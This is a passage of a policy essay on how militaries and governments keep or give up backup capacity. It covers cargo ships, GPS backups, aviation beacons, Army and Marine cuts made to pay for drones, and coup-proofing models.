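| Congressional Research Service, 2012 | It looks ready but lacks people, equipment, maintenance or training |
| Heritage Foundation, 2006 | It lacks the money to train, to sustain current operations or to modernise |
| Pentagon, 2012 | It has more units than it can fully equip or adequately train |

*A Hollow Force* (2006), by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours higher defence spending, defines hollowness broadly enough to include a well-trained army with old tanks. The Pentagon's definition is more useful for judging backups because an auditor can compare the number of units with the people and parts available to them.

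Suppose an army has ten radio teams of four people each and can now afford only 28 people. It can keep seven full teams, or keep all ten with two or three people in each. Ten teams look better on an organisation chart, but if a team needs four people to work around the clock, none of the ten could do so. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, called this kind of cut "salami-slicing" and blamed it for the hollowing of the US military in the 1970s and, to a lesser extent, the late 1990s. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the label "hollow" fits the 1990s, when the main shortage was of new weapons.

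### An insurance rule

A government can decide how much to spend on a backup by treating it as insurance. Let *p* be the chance in any year that the main system fails badly, *L* the loss that a working backup would avoid, and *R* the chance that the backup works. The backup is worth its yearly cost *C* if:

*C* < *p* × *L* × *R*

If the main system has a 2% chance of failing each year and a working backup would avoid a $20 billion loss, a backup that works 40% of the time is worth 0.02 × $20 billion × 0.4 = $160 million a year. One that works 85% of the time is worth $340 million, so each percentage point of reliability is worth $4 million a year. The 40% and 85% are close to the sealift fleet's score and its goal, but the other numbers are illustrative.

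Suppose that keeping the backup 85% reliable costs $250 million a year. The government cuts the budget to $180 million, and reliability falls to 40%.

| Choice | Yearly cost | Chance that it works | Yearly value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it fully | $250 million | 85% | $340 million | +$90 million |
| Underfund it | $180 million | 40% | $160 million | −$20 million |
| Close it | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

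A few years later, a budget official sees a backup that costs $180 million and is worth $160 million, and proposes closing it. Closing it is better than continuing to underfund it, but restoring the missing $70 million would add $180 million in value. The official has treated the backup's 40% reliability as fixed, when it is largely a result of the earlier cut. Each cut lowers reliability, which then seems to justify the next cut.

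Cutting tests has a similar effect. For a backup that develops one fault a decade, testing every five years instead of every year would lose about $65 million of value a year in this example. The budget shows the money saved on tests but not the lost reliability.

Extra funding isn't always worthwhile. If the equipment is so old that the extra $70 million would raise its reliability only from 40% to 50%, the spending would add just $40 million in value, and the government should replace the backup or close it. Officials therefore need to consider what additional spending would achieve, as well as how well the backup works now.

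The rule's main weakness is that *p* and *L* are guesses. If the yearly chance of failure is 0.2% instead of 2%, even the reliable backup is worth only $34 million a year. The rule may also undervalue backups. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss because a fire could ruin them, and a government may reasonably do the same for a backup. An enemy who knows that the backup works also has less reason to attack the main system, so a good backup can reduce *p*.

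### Why the cargo fleet was not renewed

The Navy's 2018 plan to renew the reserve cargo fleet was to extend ships' service lives from 50 to 60 years, buy used ships and later build new ones. By February 2025 the Navy had completed 6 of 31 extensions and 7 of about 26 purchases, and had not started building any new ships. The DoD Inspector General found a different cause for each shortfall.

The six extensions cost about $6.7 million, or little more than $1 million per ship. But officials said that extensions were becoming more expensive and usually did not make the ships more reliable. They were probably thinking mostly of the cost of keeping the ships running afterwards. The average ship in the reserve was over 40 years old, repairs were costing more, and some parts were no longer available in a reasonable time. In April 2020 the board that oversees the fleet's renewal cut planned extensions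 from 31 to 8 and decided to retire 7 of the original 31 ships early. This was defensible by the insurance rule, provided that other ships replaced them.

Congress made replacement difficult by limiting the Pentagon to 10 used foreign-built ships. American shipyards rarely build the type needed, which has ramps for driving tanks aboard, because it has no commercial market in the United States. The Navy asked Congress to lift the limit five times between the 2018 and 2025 financial years, and Congress refused each time. Only five of the seven ships purchased had joined the reserve by February 2025.

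Transportation Command officials said the Navy ended its programme for new ships in 2019 because of high costs. Navy officials said the money went to used ships instead, but could not provide enough documents to prove it. Congress would let the Navy buy only a small number of used ships.

Split responsibility may also have hurt the fleet. Transportation Command says what ships it needs, the Navy pays for renewing them, and the civilian Maritime Administration owns and maintains them. The fleet and commercial ships together carry about 90% of the combat equipment that Army and Marine Corps units take overseas. The Navy therefore has to use money it could spend on warships to renew ships that mostly carry other services' equipment.

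The inspector general recommended a yearly review of the plan. The Navy disagreed, saying the board already conducted one, but it produced no records of such reviews. Fourteen ships left the reserve in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, more than the total number of foreign-built ships that Congress had allowed the Pentagon to buy.

Congress has also approved building up to 10 new ships, but only if money is appropriated for them. It put the same condition on a backup for GPS.

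### LORAN-C and the missing GPS backup

LORAN-C was a radio navigation system run by the US Coast Guard. Receivers worked out their position by comparing when pulses from different ground towers arrived. The signals were much stronger than GPS signals, so they were harder to jam. A federal committee had decided to upgrade the system to a version called eLoran as a backup for GPS, but the plan was abandoned in 2009, according to *7 PNT Policy Myths*, a column in the satellite-navigation magazine *Inside GNSS*.

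President Barack Obama declared LORAN-C obsolete in May 2009. That October, Congress allowed the Coast Guard to close it if the head of the Coast Guard certified that the closure would not harm safety at sea and the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need the system as a backup for GPS. The Coast Guard began switching it off in February 2010. Eight months later, another law required the Secretary to finish a study of whether the country needed a backup for GPS, according to *United States Code*, a US government website's summary of GPS laws.

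In 2014 Congress restricted the dismantling of the old LORAN sites, and in 2016 it authorised the Coast Guard to work with companies and universities on a backup. In December 2018 it passed the National Timing Resilience and Security Act. Phone networks and many other systems use GPS satellites as precise clocks, and the act says the Secretary of Transportation "shall provide for" a land-based alternative, subject to the availability of appropriations.

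Eight years later the system still doesn't exist. No administration has asked Congress for the money, and the funds Congress did provide have all gone to studies and trials, according to *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation. The foundation campaigns for such a backup, but official documents support its main point. The Department of Transportation (2021) told Congress that a 2017 law had ordered three departments to plan a demonstration based on a study required by the previous year's defence law. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Shreve, 2026), proposed in the House of Representatives in June 2026, describes the timing system as "as-yet unimplemented".

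The Pentagon may build its own GPS backup. On 30 October 2026 Dale Marks, an assistant secretary of defence, mentioned "ground-based GPS" as part of a programme to protect military bases in the United States. He gave no details, according to RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026), so it is unclear whether civilians could use the system.

In RNTF's *Decades-old budget lies still harming National Security* (2026), three retired officials from the defence, transport and homeland security departments blame budget claims made in the 2000s for the lack of a GPS backup. They sit on RNTF's board, and their account of other people's motives is one-sided. The value of keeping LORAN-C is also hard to judge, since it needed an upgrade and most sailors already used GPS. But the government closed LORAN-C before it had finished studying whether it needed a GPS backup, which supports part of their complaint.

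### Radio beacons for aircraft

Pilots in the United States still have a ground-based alternative to GPS, a network of radio beacons called VORs (very high frequency omnidirectional range) that show an aircraft's direction from the station. When aviation moved to GPS, the Federal Aviation Administration decided to keep a smaller number of these beacons (FAA, 2016).

The plan saved money by making each beacon cover more ground. The FAA had counted on a beacon's signal up to 40 nautical miles away at 5,000 feet above the ground, and the plan extended this to 70, which roughly tripled the area each beacon covers. This let the FAA plan to retire about 300 of its roughly 900 beacons on the US mainland and still provide nearly continuous coverage at that height, according to its *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025). A pilot who lost GPS could fly to an airport within 100 nautical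 miles that has a landing approach that doesn't need GPS.

But the FAA has run short of money for the plan. Lawrence (2026) announced in *FAA Navigation Programs Update* that the programme would close in July 2026 because of "funding constraints and agency prioritization". By then the FAA had retired only 215 beacons, since each closure requires a study, public comments and changes to flight routes. The agency will therefore keep more beacons than it planned, but it has no contracts to replace them. More than 700 need upkeep, and most of the FAA's navigation beacons are over 30 years old. One option is to take parts from some beacons to repair others.

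The VOR network is already deteriorating. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal submitted in March, reports that many beacons are out of service and that coverage gaps remain, partly because the programme is "ending prematurely". The proposal suggests shading the gaps on pilots' charts.

Airliners have a better-funded backup to GPS. Their computers can work out a position from the distances to two ground stations, with help from inertial sensors, and the FAA is adding about 123 stations to fill gaps in this network. It expects to finish the high-altitude part in 2027 and the part for busy airports in 2035. The stations are also useful while GPS is working. For example, the new coverage opened a 591-nautical-mile route from Oregon to Las Vegas, at high altitude, to aircraft without satellite navigation.

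### Why some backups lasted

| Backup | Legal duty | Who is responsible | Daily use | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORAN-C | None after officials certified that the country did not need it | Coast Guard | Little by 2009 | Closed |
| GPS timing backup | Government must provide it if Congress supplies the money | Secretary of Transportation | None | Not built |
| VOR beacons | Some air routes legally depend on them | FAA | Yes | Working, with gaps |
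| Distance stations for airliners | Airlines must carry navigation that works without GPS | FAA | Yes | Expanding |
| Reserve cargo ships | Pentagon sets the capacity it wants | Three agencies | Occasional | Shrinking |

Legal duties seem to protect a backup best when they bind its users as well as the government. Federal law defines certain airways by their VOR beacons, so the FAA cannot switch off one of those beacons without redrawing the routes it defines. Commercial operators must also carry navigation equipment that does not rely on GPS, which gives them a reason to complain if the ground stations fail. The timing law, by contrast, binds only one department, and only when money is available.

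A named owner helps less if other people get most of the benefit. The FAA runs both the beacons and the air traffic control system that would have to cope without them. The Secretary of Transportation is the named owner of the timing backup, but phone companies, other industries and the armed forces would get much of the benefit. The Pentagon's leadership on navigation has also drawn criticism. RNTF's *GAO Dings DOD on PNT Leadership... Again* (2026) describes another GAO report on it, published in October 2026.

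Daily use probably protects a backup best, because a pilot who tunes in to a dead beacon notices at once. Daily use also gives a system supporters in years when nothing goes wrong. The three retired officials recount that in 1977, when the armed services doubted that they needed GPS, a congressional staff member supported it because the same satellites would carry sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Dana Goward, one of the three, now argues that any GPS backup should serve both civilians and the military.

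Five systems are too few to tell these causes apart, especially since the aircraft beacons have all three advantages. The VOR network shows that daily use can keep a system open without securing money for its upkeep.

For police and soldiers, the cheapest way to keep a backup in daily use is to give it a regular job, as Chula Vista does with its patrol officers and the Ukrainian mortar team did with its field telephone, so that nobody has to defend a separate budget for it.

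## Cutting older weapons and human units to pay for autonomous ones

Armed forces also give up backups on purpose. **Divestment** means retiring weapons or disbanding units to free money and people for something else. Removing a unit from the organisation chart is more honest than leaving it there hollow, but it can be harder to reverse, because a hollow unit still has some of its people.

### From budget proposal to retirement

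In the United States, divestment usually takes five steps:

1. A military service decides what to give up while it prepares its budget, and counts on the savings in its five-year plan.
2. The president sends the budget request to Congress.
3. Congress accepts, changes or rejects the proposal in two yearly laws, one that sets defence policy and one that provides money.
4. The service closes the unit. It reassigns or retrains the soldiers and sends the equipment to other units, storage, allies or the scrapyard.
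5. The money and posts go to new weapons and units, if Congress agrees.

Most of the savings come from wages, fuel, repairs and upgrades, since the service paid for the equipment years earlier.

The surest way for Congress to stop a service from retiring weapons is to write a minimum number into law. The Navy, for example, must keep at least 11 aircraft carriers and 31 amphibious ships, which carry Marines and their vehicles. In 2014 the Air Force proposed retiring all its A-10s, slow aircraft designed to attack tanks, and Congress refused. It later required the Air Force to keep at least 171 of them, and began to lower that number only for 2023. A service can comply with such a law and still cut pilot training and spare parts, leaving aircraft that aren't ready to fight.

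Congress can also use the much weaker tool of demanding an explanation. A Senate committee told the Army to report by 15 February 2026 on what technology could take over scouting from its air cavalry squadrons, units of attack helicopters that look for the enemy. The Army had closed seven of the squadrons by 15 December 2025, two months before the report was due, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026).

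### The Marine Corps gives up its tanks

The Marine Corps made the most complete cut of this kind. In March 2020 its commandant, General David Berger, announced Force Design 2030, a plan to close all three tank battalions, cut infantry battalions from 24 to 21 and cannon batteries from 21 to 5, and shrink the Corps by about 12,000 people over ten years. In return, the Marines were to get three times as many rocket batteries and twice as many drone squadrons. The tank battalions had closed by the end of 2021.

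Berger expected the Marines to fight China from small islands, where heavy tanks are hard to land and supply. If Marines needed tanks elsewhere, the Army would provide them. In 2022 a group of retired generals, including former commandants, publicly opposed the plan. They argued that Marines have to be ready to fight anywhere, and that the Corps was giving up proven weapons before it had the new ones. The Corps later decided to keep seven cannon batteries instead of five.

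The Marines can reasonably rely on Army tanks if the tanks can arrive in time. Many would have to cross the ocean on the reserve cargo fleet that scored 40.7% in its 2019 test. The Marines' own tanks also travelled by sea, but some sailed with the Marines who would use them.

### Army posts that were already empty

In February 2024 the Army announced a cut of about 24,000 posts, almost 5% of its force. According to Baldor (2024), in *Army to slash thousands of jobs in major revamp for future wars*, an Army document described the cuts as "spaces" not "faces", meaning posts rather than soldiers. The Army had posts for 494,000 active-duty soldiers but only about 445,000 soldiers, which left about 49,000 posts empty. Lowering the number of posts to 470,000 raised the share filled from 90% to almost 95% without adding soldiers.

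The headline figure understates how much the Army changed. Baldor lists these cuts:

| Type of post | Posts cut |
|---|---|
| Engineers and similar jobs tied to fighting insurgents | About 10,000 |
| Cavalry, infantry and Stryker (wheeled armoured vehicle) brigades, and units that train foreign forces | About 10,000 |
| Training and other posts | 6,500 |
| Units that rarely deploy | 2,700 |
| Special operations | About 3,000 |

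The cuts add up to about 32,200 posts. The Army also added about 7,500, mostly for air defence, shooting down drones and new long-range strike units. The difference is 24,700, so 24,000 is probably the net cut.

Closing an empty post does not immediately reduce fallback capacity, but it removes a place that a recruit could have filled later. Recruiting soon improved. In 2025 the Army met its yearly goal early, with more than 61,000 recruits, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders propose bolstering lethality through transformation*.

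### The Army Transformation Initiative

The 2025 cuts also removed human units. On 30 April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to cut units and weapons he considered outdated. The next day, in *Letter to the Force* (2025), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and Army chief of staff General Randy George told soldiers that the Army was "trading weight for speed, and mass for decisive force."

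| What the Army is cutting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in an infantry brigade | About 4,500 | About 1,900 |
| Air cavalry squadrons | One or more in each active aviation brigade | Seven closed by December 2025 |
| Brigades that train foreign forces | 6 | 2 |

The Army plans to convert all 34 of its infantry brigades, 14 active and 20 in the part-time National Guard. If each loses 2,600 posts, the Army will cut 88,400 in total. The eight brigades converted by December 2025 would account for 20,800 of those. These totals overstate the loss of infantry, because a brigade also includes gunners, engineers and drivers, and some of their jobs move to other units. The Army as a whole is growing, and its 2027 budget request would add 18,300 soldiers, mainly for air defence, artillery, cyber operations and defence against drones.

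Aviation is losing people faster. In October 2025 the Army began choosing which junior officers and warrant officers would leave, and it planned to move about 6,500 of them to other work (Seck 2025, *Army begins ‘talent panels’ to cut 6,500 manned aviation jobs*). Ground scouting is shrinking too. In July 2026 the Army retired a cavalry squadron descended from the Buffalo Soldiers, the Black regiments of the nineteenth century (Barrett 2026, *Army sunsets legendary Buffalo Soldiers unit*).

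### Whether the helicopters were worth keeping

Supporters of the cuts argue that old weapons use up money and would not survive a modern war. George described the older Apache attack helicopters as "very expensive to maintain" and expected a higher share of the Army's aircraft to be ready without them, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Iranian drones downed an Army helicopter in 2026. Driscoll estimated that the whole initiative could save $48 billion over five years.

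Driscoll was also willing to cancel new equipment. The Booker, a light tank the Army had just begun to receive, had turned out too heavy for the job. He called the Booker "a classic example of sunk cost fallacy", the mistake of continuing with something because of the money already spent on it.

Critics doubt that anything is ready to replace the helicopters. R.D. Hooker, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, calculated that closing one squadron removes half of a division's 48 Apaches, and called this "a massive reduction in combat power". In May 2026 a group of lawmakers asked Hegseth how the cuts would affect suppliers and production lines. If factories close, rebuilding a unit later becomes much harder.

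The $48 billion is weak evidence for the cuts because the Army's 2026 budget request did not show the total savings in a form Congress could check. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee and broadly supported the initiative, told Army leaders, "we need to see your homework." Hegseth said in May 2026 that the Pentagon was taking another look at the helicopter decisions.

The history of scouting helicopters gives the critics some support. The Army retired its Kiowa scout helicopters in the 2010s and gave much of their work to Apaches. In early 2024 it cancelled a new crewed scout helicopter after spending billions of dollars, and decided to use drones for those missions, according to Military Times' *SecDef wields axe to brass, HQs, formations to fashion leaner Army* (2025). It then closed Apache squadrons that had filled in for the Kiowas. Each cut was easier to defend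 because another system could do the work. But by the end of 2025, the Army relied on drones for much of the scouting that three kinds of crewed helicopter had done or were meant to do.

### Drones now cost more than the cuts save

The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for drones and related work in its 2027 budget. In October 2026 Hegseth said that it also wanted roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the first amount:

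| Purpose | 2027 request |
|---|---|
| Buying drones and robots | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying troops under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Autonomous systems that work together | $4.5 billion |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 billion |

It is less clear what the other $50 billion would buy, and not all of it may go to drones.

If the Army really saved $48 billion over five years, that would be $9.6 billion a year, or less than a fifth of the 2027 request. The comparison is rough, because the request covers all the armed services and the savings come from only one. But it suggests that closing human units can pay for only a modest share of the drones, and that most of the money has to be new. The stronger reason to close them may be to free up soldiers, since Congress limits how many the Army has and a soldier who flies drones full time cannot also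 crew a helicopter.

The Army is organising for that shift. On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to create the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). His memo also requires the Army to design autonomous systems into at least six types of formation, including aviation, armour and supply, and to allow drone specialists in every unit that could use them, according to *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that one office will buy the Army's priority autonomous systems.

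The Army formed FASCOM by renaming its Futures and Concepts Command (Sampson 2026, *LaNeve to industry*). A three-star general will lead it, and one of its first tasks is to build autonomous systems for corps, which are formations of several divisions, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army’s new autonomy command*.

Hegseth also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command for all the armed services, ready to begin work by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires a law, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the project's leaders as writing that if Congress does not pass one, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could therefore build part of the command before lawmakers agree to it.

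### Britain retires ships, helicopters and drones

British ministers can retire a weapon without a vote in Parliament. In November 2024 Defence Secretary John Healey announced that Britain would retire two amphibious assault ships, a frigate, two naval tankers, 31 helicopters and the army's 46 Watchkeeper drones. He expected the cuts to save up to £500 million over five years.

Some of what Britain gave up was already out of use, as with the American posts in 2024. Healey told Parliament that neither assault ship had been due to return to sea before its planned retirement in the 2030s. Retiring them early ended the chance of bringing them back in an emergency, though the navy was already short of sailors to crew them.

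The list also mixes old and new equipment. The Puma helicopter entered British service in 1971 and the Watchkeeper drone in 2014. By 2024 Watchkeeper was outdated too, because drones were changing quickly, as the war in Ukraine had shown.

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended that the army get 20% of its fighting power from crewed vehicles, 40% from reusable drones and 40% from single-use weapons such as shells and attack drones. It recommended keeping at least 73,000 full-time soldiers, and adding more when money allowed, rather than cutting soldiers to reach this mix.

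### The drone battalion that went back to infantry

In August 2026, by contrast, General Christopher LaNeve, the US Army's acting chief of staff, ordered a drone warfare battalion to return to airborne infantry, according to ABC News' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe* (2026). In November 2025, 600 soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade, which is based in Italy and Germany, had formed the battalion to study drone warfare. They built their own drones and practised methods that Ukraine had developed.

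LaNeve had just published *The Army Azimuth* (2026), a short statement of the Army's direction. In it he wrote, "Today we emphasize the fundamentals of Soldiering", and listed individual readiness and small-unit tactical skills. He also called for soldiers to use autonomy and artificial intelligence.

The Army presented the change as the end of an experiment. The battalion would finish two large exercises in Germany and then, as planned, pass on its findings to the people who design Army units. One official told ABC News that the exercises had always been meant as the "culminating event", after which the Army would reconsider the battalion's future. But the official also said most people had expected the battalion to continue while George was chief of staff.

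Four lawmakers, a Democrat, two Republicans and an independent, asked for the data and analysis behind the decision. They called the battalion "a prudent response" at a time when war was changing faster than ordinary units could adapt (ABC News, *Lawmakers ask Army to explain*, 2026). They also worried that the United States would learn less from Ukraine. They described American support for Europe and Ukraine as "uneven and inconsistent" (Sampson, *The Army shut down a specialized drone unit*, 2026).

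Personal disputes may also have played a part. Hegseth had removed George, one of the battalion's main supporters, in April. Current and former officials told CBS News that the decision came amid tension between LaNeve and the officers who had promoted the unit (*U.S. Army moves to end drone battalion*, 2026). None of this shows that the decision was wrong. George had argued for giving drones to ordinary soldiers as well as specialists, and FASCOM's orders six weeks later pushed drones into more of the Army. In November the Trump administration nominated LaNeve to be the permanent chief of staff (Sampson, *LaNeve formally nominated for Army chief of staff role*, 2026).

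The episode is weak evidence that the Army is rebuilding its fallback capacity, because it involves only 600 soldiers in an army of more than 440,000. But it shows that a change is easy to reverse when the people stay together. The soldiers had been infantry until ten months earlier, so by Tatel's rule for unpractised skills they would have lost about one standard deviation of accuracy (0.25 + 0.08 × 10 = 1.05), which a refresher course could probably restore.

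### How long it takes to rebuild

A unit that has closed completely takes much longer to bring back.

| What a force has to rebuild | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| A basic infantry soldier or tank crew member | 22 weeks |
| A trained and fully manned American brigade | 30 months |
| A fighter pilot who can lead combat missions | 5 years |
| An experienced staff sergeant | 8 to 10 years |
| Britain's maritime patrol force | 10 years |

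The 22 weeks cover only a recruit's first course. A tank crew then needs months of practice together before it can reliably find and hit targets.

Army leaders gave Congress the brigade figure in 2015 while arguing against further cuts, so they had a reason to stress how slow rebuilding is. But the figure may still be too short for a large expansion, because it depends on the Army being able to take sergeants and officers from elsewhere. Suppose a new brigade needs 300 experienced sergeants. An army with 30 other brigades can take ten from each. If it needs ten new brigades at once, it has to take 100 from each, a third of their experienced sergeants.

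GAO estimated in 2018 that training a pilot takes five years and costs $3 million to $11 million, depending on the aircraft. Army helicopter pilots train for a different job than the pilots in that estimate, so five years is only a rough guide to how long it would take to replace the aviators now leaving.

In 2010 the British government gave up the Nimrod, the aircraft that searched the sea for submarines, and cancelled its replacement. Britain's next submarine-hunting aircraft, American-built Poseidons, began arriving in 2020. In the meantime the Royal Air Force posted some of its crews to allied air forces, in a programme called Seedcorn, so that they could keep practising. This was far cheaper than running a fleet and left Britain with people who could teach the new crews, but it depended on allies who still flew such aircraft.

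The United States had something similar in its brigades for training foreign forces, which consisted mostly of officers and sergeants. The Army had expected to fill them with recruits in an emergency, making them full combat brigades. It is now keeping two of the six. The experienced soldiers are moving to other units, so the Army still has their skills, but it has fewer ready-made sets of leaders.

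### When a cut pays for itself

A simple rule combines the savings from closing a unit with the time needed to rebuild it. Let *S* be the yearly saving and *q* the chance in any year that the force will need the unit. Let *B* be the cost of rebuilding it, *H* the harm done by each year without it, and *T* the number of years that rebuilding takes. Closing the unit is worthwhile if:

*S* > *q* × (*B* + *H* × *T*)

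Suppose closing a unit saves $100 million a year, the chance of needing it is 2% a year, rebuilding it costs $500 million, and each year without it once it is needed does $1 billion of harm. If the force can rebuild the unit in two and a half years, the expected loss is 0.02 × ($0.5 billion + $2.5 billion) = $60 million a year, which is less than the savings, so the cut is worthwhile. If rebuilding takes ten years, the expected loss is $210 million a year, which is more than the savings.

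This assumes that nothing else can do the unit's job. If drones can do half of it, *H* falls by half, and the ten-year loss drops to $110 million, about the same as the saving. Supporters and critics of the helicopter cuts disagree largely about how much of the job drones can do. The rule also treats drone failure and war as unrelated, although an enemy would try to jam the drones just when the force needed them.

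### Old weapons are not always analog

Soldiers and politicians often call older equipment "legacy", but a legacy weapon may depend on satellites and data links as much as a new one. It provides fallback capacity only if people can still use it when those fail.

| What forces are giving up | What it needs to work | Fallback lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Eagle (US) and Watchkeeper (UK) drones | A data link to a ground crew | Almost none |
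| Older Apache helicopters | Complex electronics, fuel and parts | Some, since the crew can fly and look for the enemy without a data link |
| Marine Corps tanks | Fuel, parts and heavy transport | Moderate, since the crew can aim and turn the turret by hand |
| Infantry posts | Food, water, ammunition and recent practice | Potentially the most |

Driscoll and George list the Gray Eagle drone among the Army's obsolete equipment. Retiring it removes almost no backup, because jamming that stops a new drone may well stop the Gray Eagle too. Cancelling an old radio network or a GPS-guided shell also removes little backup if its replacement fails for the same reasons.

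Saving an old unit doesn't necessarily preserve a backup either. In *Fighting for Information*, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues against cutting the Apache helicopter squadrons. He would give the helicopters better radar and combine them with armed drones and TITAN, a ground station that uses AI to analyse data from many sensors. This might make the squadrons much better at finding the enemy, but it would also make them more dependent on the network unless their crews kept practising without it.

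Infantry are different because they can hold ground, search a building or guard a road with very little equipment. They are also the hardest to replace with machines, as the shortage of infantry in Ukraine shows. But the Army's new infantry brigades are smaller, partly so they can move faster with light vehicles and drones. Each soldier may therefore depend more on machines than before and be a weaker backup if those machines fail.

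The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask the Army how it will judge whether the smaller brigades work. A useful test would be to jam the drones and data links of a 1,900-soldier brigade and one of the remaining 4,500-soldier brigades in an exercise, then compare how much ground each can hold and for how long.

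## Whether a ruler would keep human units that could refuse orders

The American and British governments closed human units mainly to free money and people for other things. A ruler who fears her own army has another reason to close them, because soldiers who can take over when the machines fail can also seize the government or refuse to defend it.

### The guardianship dilemma

The **guardianship dilemma** is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Machiavelli warned that a skilled mercenary captain will pursue his own greatness and an unskilled one will ruin his employer. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

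Many scholars had reasoned that a strong outside enemy makes the problem worse, because it forces the ruler to build a strong army. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a grave threat can make the army more loyal. Their model has three steps:

1. The ruler picks a general and decides how strong an army to give him.
2. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, in which he has to defeat the ruler's own guard.
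3. An outside enemy, foreign or domestic, attacks whoever is then in power.

In each fight, a side's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two sides' combined strength. The guard's strength is 1. The general values ruling the country at 1 and death or prison at 0. If *b* is the value of his position under the present ruler, *c* the cost of attempting a coup, *S* the strength of his army and *T* the strength of the enemy, he stays loyal when:

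*T* ≥ (*S* ÷ *c*) × (*S* ÷ (*S* + 1) − *b* − *c*)

A general who rebels has to defeat the guard and then the enemy, while a loyal general has to defeat only the enemy. The stronger the enemy, the less likely the rebel is to live to enjoy power.

For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.3, and made the general 16 times as competent as the ruler. Their formulas then give:

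| Strength of the enemy | Army the ruler would build if coups were impossible | Strongest army that stays loyal | Ruler's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 50% |

Against the weak enemy, a general with an army of strength 3 would rebel. He would beat both the ruler and the enemy 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). After losses from the coup, his expected payoff would be 0.26, compared with 0.19 for staying loyal, so the ruler gives him a smaller army. Against the strong enemy, a general with an army of strength 4 could expect 0.10 from a coup and 0.125 from loyalty. The ruler can therefore arm him fully without risking a coup, though she is more likely to lose to the enemy.

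In the model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always choose an army size that prevents a coup. Coups happen because the general knows more about the enemy's strength than she does. If she builds an army of strength 4 and the enemy turns out to be weak, the general rebels and has an 80% chance of defeating her guard. If she builds an army of strength 2.2 to avoid a coup and the enemy turns out to be strong, she has only a 35% chance of survival.

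The model leaves out a lot, including the general's need to persuade other officers to join him. It also treats every weapon as equally useful in a coup and in a war, though McMahon and Slantchev concede that submarines are not. They cite studies that found fewer coups during wars and crises. That fits their theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that soldiers at the front have less opportunity to seize the capital. In March 2012, Malian soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters. McMahon and Slantchev use the case to show that an enemy remains after a coup, but it also shows that a serious and obvious threat does not always keep soldiers loyal.

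### Soldiers can also stand aside

An army can bring down a ruler without a coup by staying in barracks during a mass uprising or a rebellion. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. A competent army often survives a change of regime because the new rulers need one too, so soldiers who expect to keep their jobs have little reason to die for the old ruler.

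In Paine's model the ruler chooses between a competent army and a "personalist" one, which fights less well but has nothing to hope for if she falls. Paine, in *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”*, gives the formulas behind the choice. Suppose that ruling the country would be worth 100 points to the officers of a competent army, and that serving the present ruler is worth 50. If they fight an uprising, they win 60% of the time. If they fight and lose, the new rulers treat them half as well as if they had stood aside. Let *N* be the value of standing aside. Fighting is then worth:

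0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0.5 × *N* = 30 + 0.2*N*

The officers stand aside when *N*, the value of what the new regime offers them, is above 37.5 points, or three-quarters of what they have now. If the rebels are revolutionaries who would shoot the officers, *N* is 0 and the army fights.

The ruler's choice of army therefore depends on what the officers expect after her fall:

| What officers expect after the ruler falls | How a competent army would betray her | Which army she chooses |
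|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Coup | Personalist against weak uprisings, competent against strong ones |
| Something in between | Coup if the uprising is weak, standing aside if it is strong | The same |
| A comfortable future | Standing aside | Personalist, however strong the uprising |

Paine agrees with McMahon and Slantchev that danger can produce loyalty, but only when the danger threatens the officers as much as the ruler. A capable army may be no help to the ruler against an ordinary protest movement.

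Both models start from the fact that soldiers have interests of their own. A robot that simply follows its owner's orders would be as loyal as a personalist army and might also fight well, so automation could greatly change the ruler's choice.

### What coup-proofing does

Rulers have dealt with the dilemma mostly through **coup-proofing**, which means taking measures to stop the armed forces from seizing power. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) found that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria all filled sensitive posts on the basis of family, ethnic or religious loyalty, built a second armed force beside the regular army, and set up several security agencies that also watched one another. They also encouraged professional expertise in the regular army and funded all these measures. Other rulers have hired foreign guards, such as the Scandinavians employed by Byzantine emperors, because foreigners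 have no local faction to support.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, appointing loyal generals works by raising *b*, the value of a general's position under the ruler. If the ruler in their example picks a general from a group whose position under her is worth 0.4 instead of 0.25, she can safely give him an army of strength 3, which would otherwise have tempted him to overthrow her. They also doubt the common claim that dictators prefer incompetent officers, because their ruler always hires the most competent general she can find and limits his resources instead.

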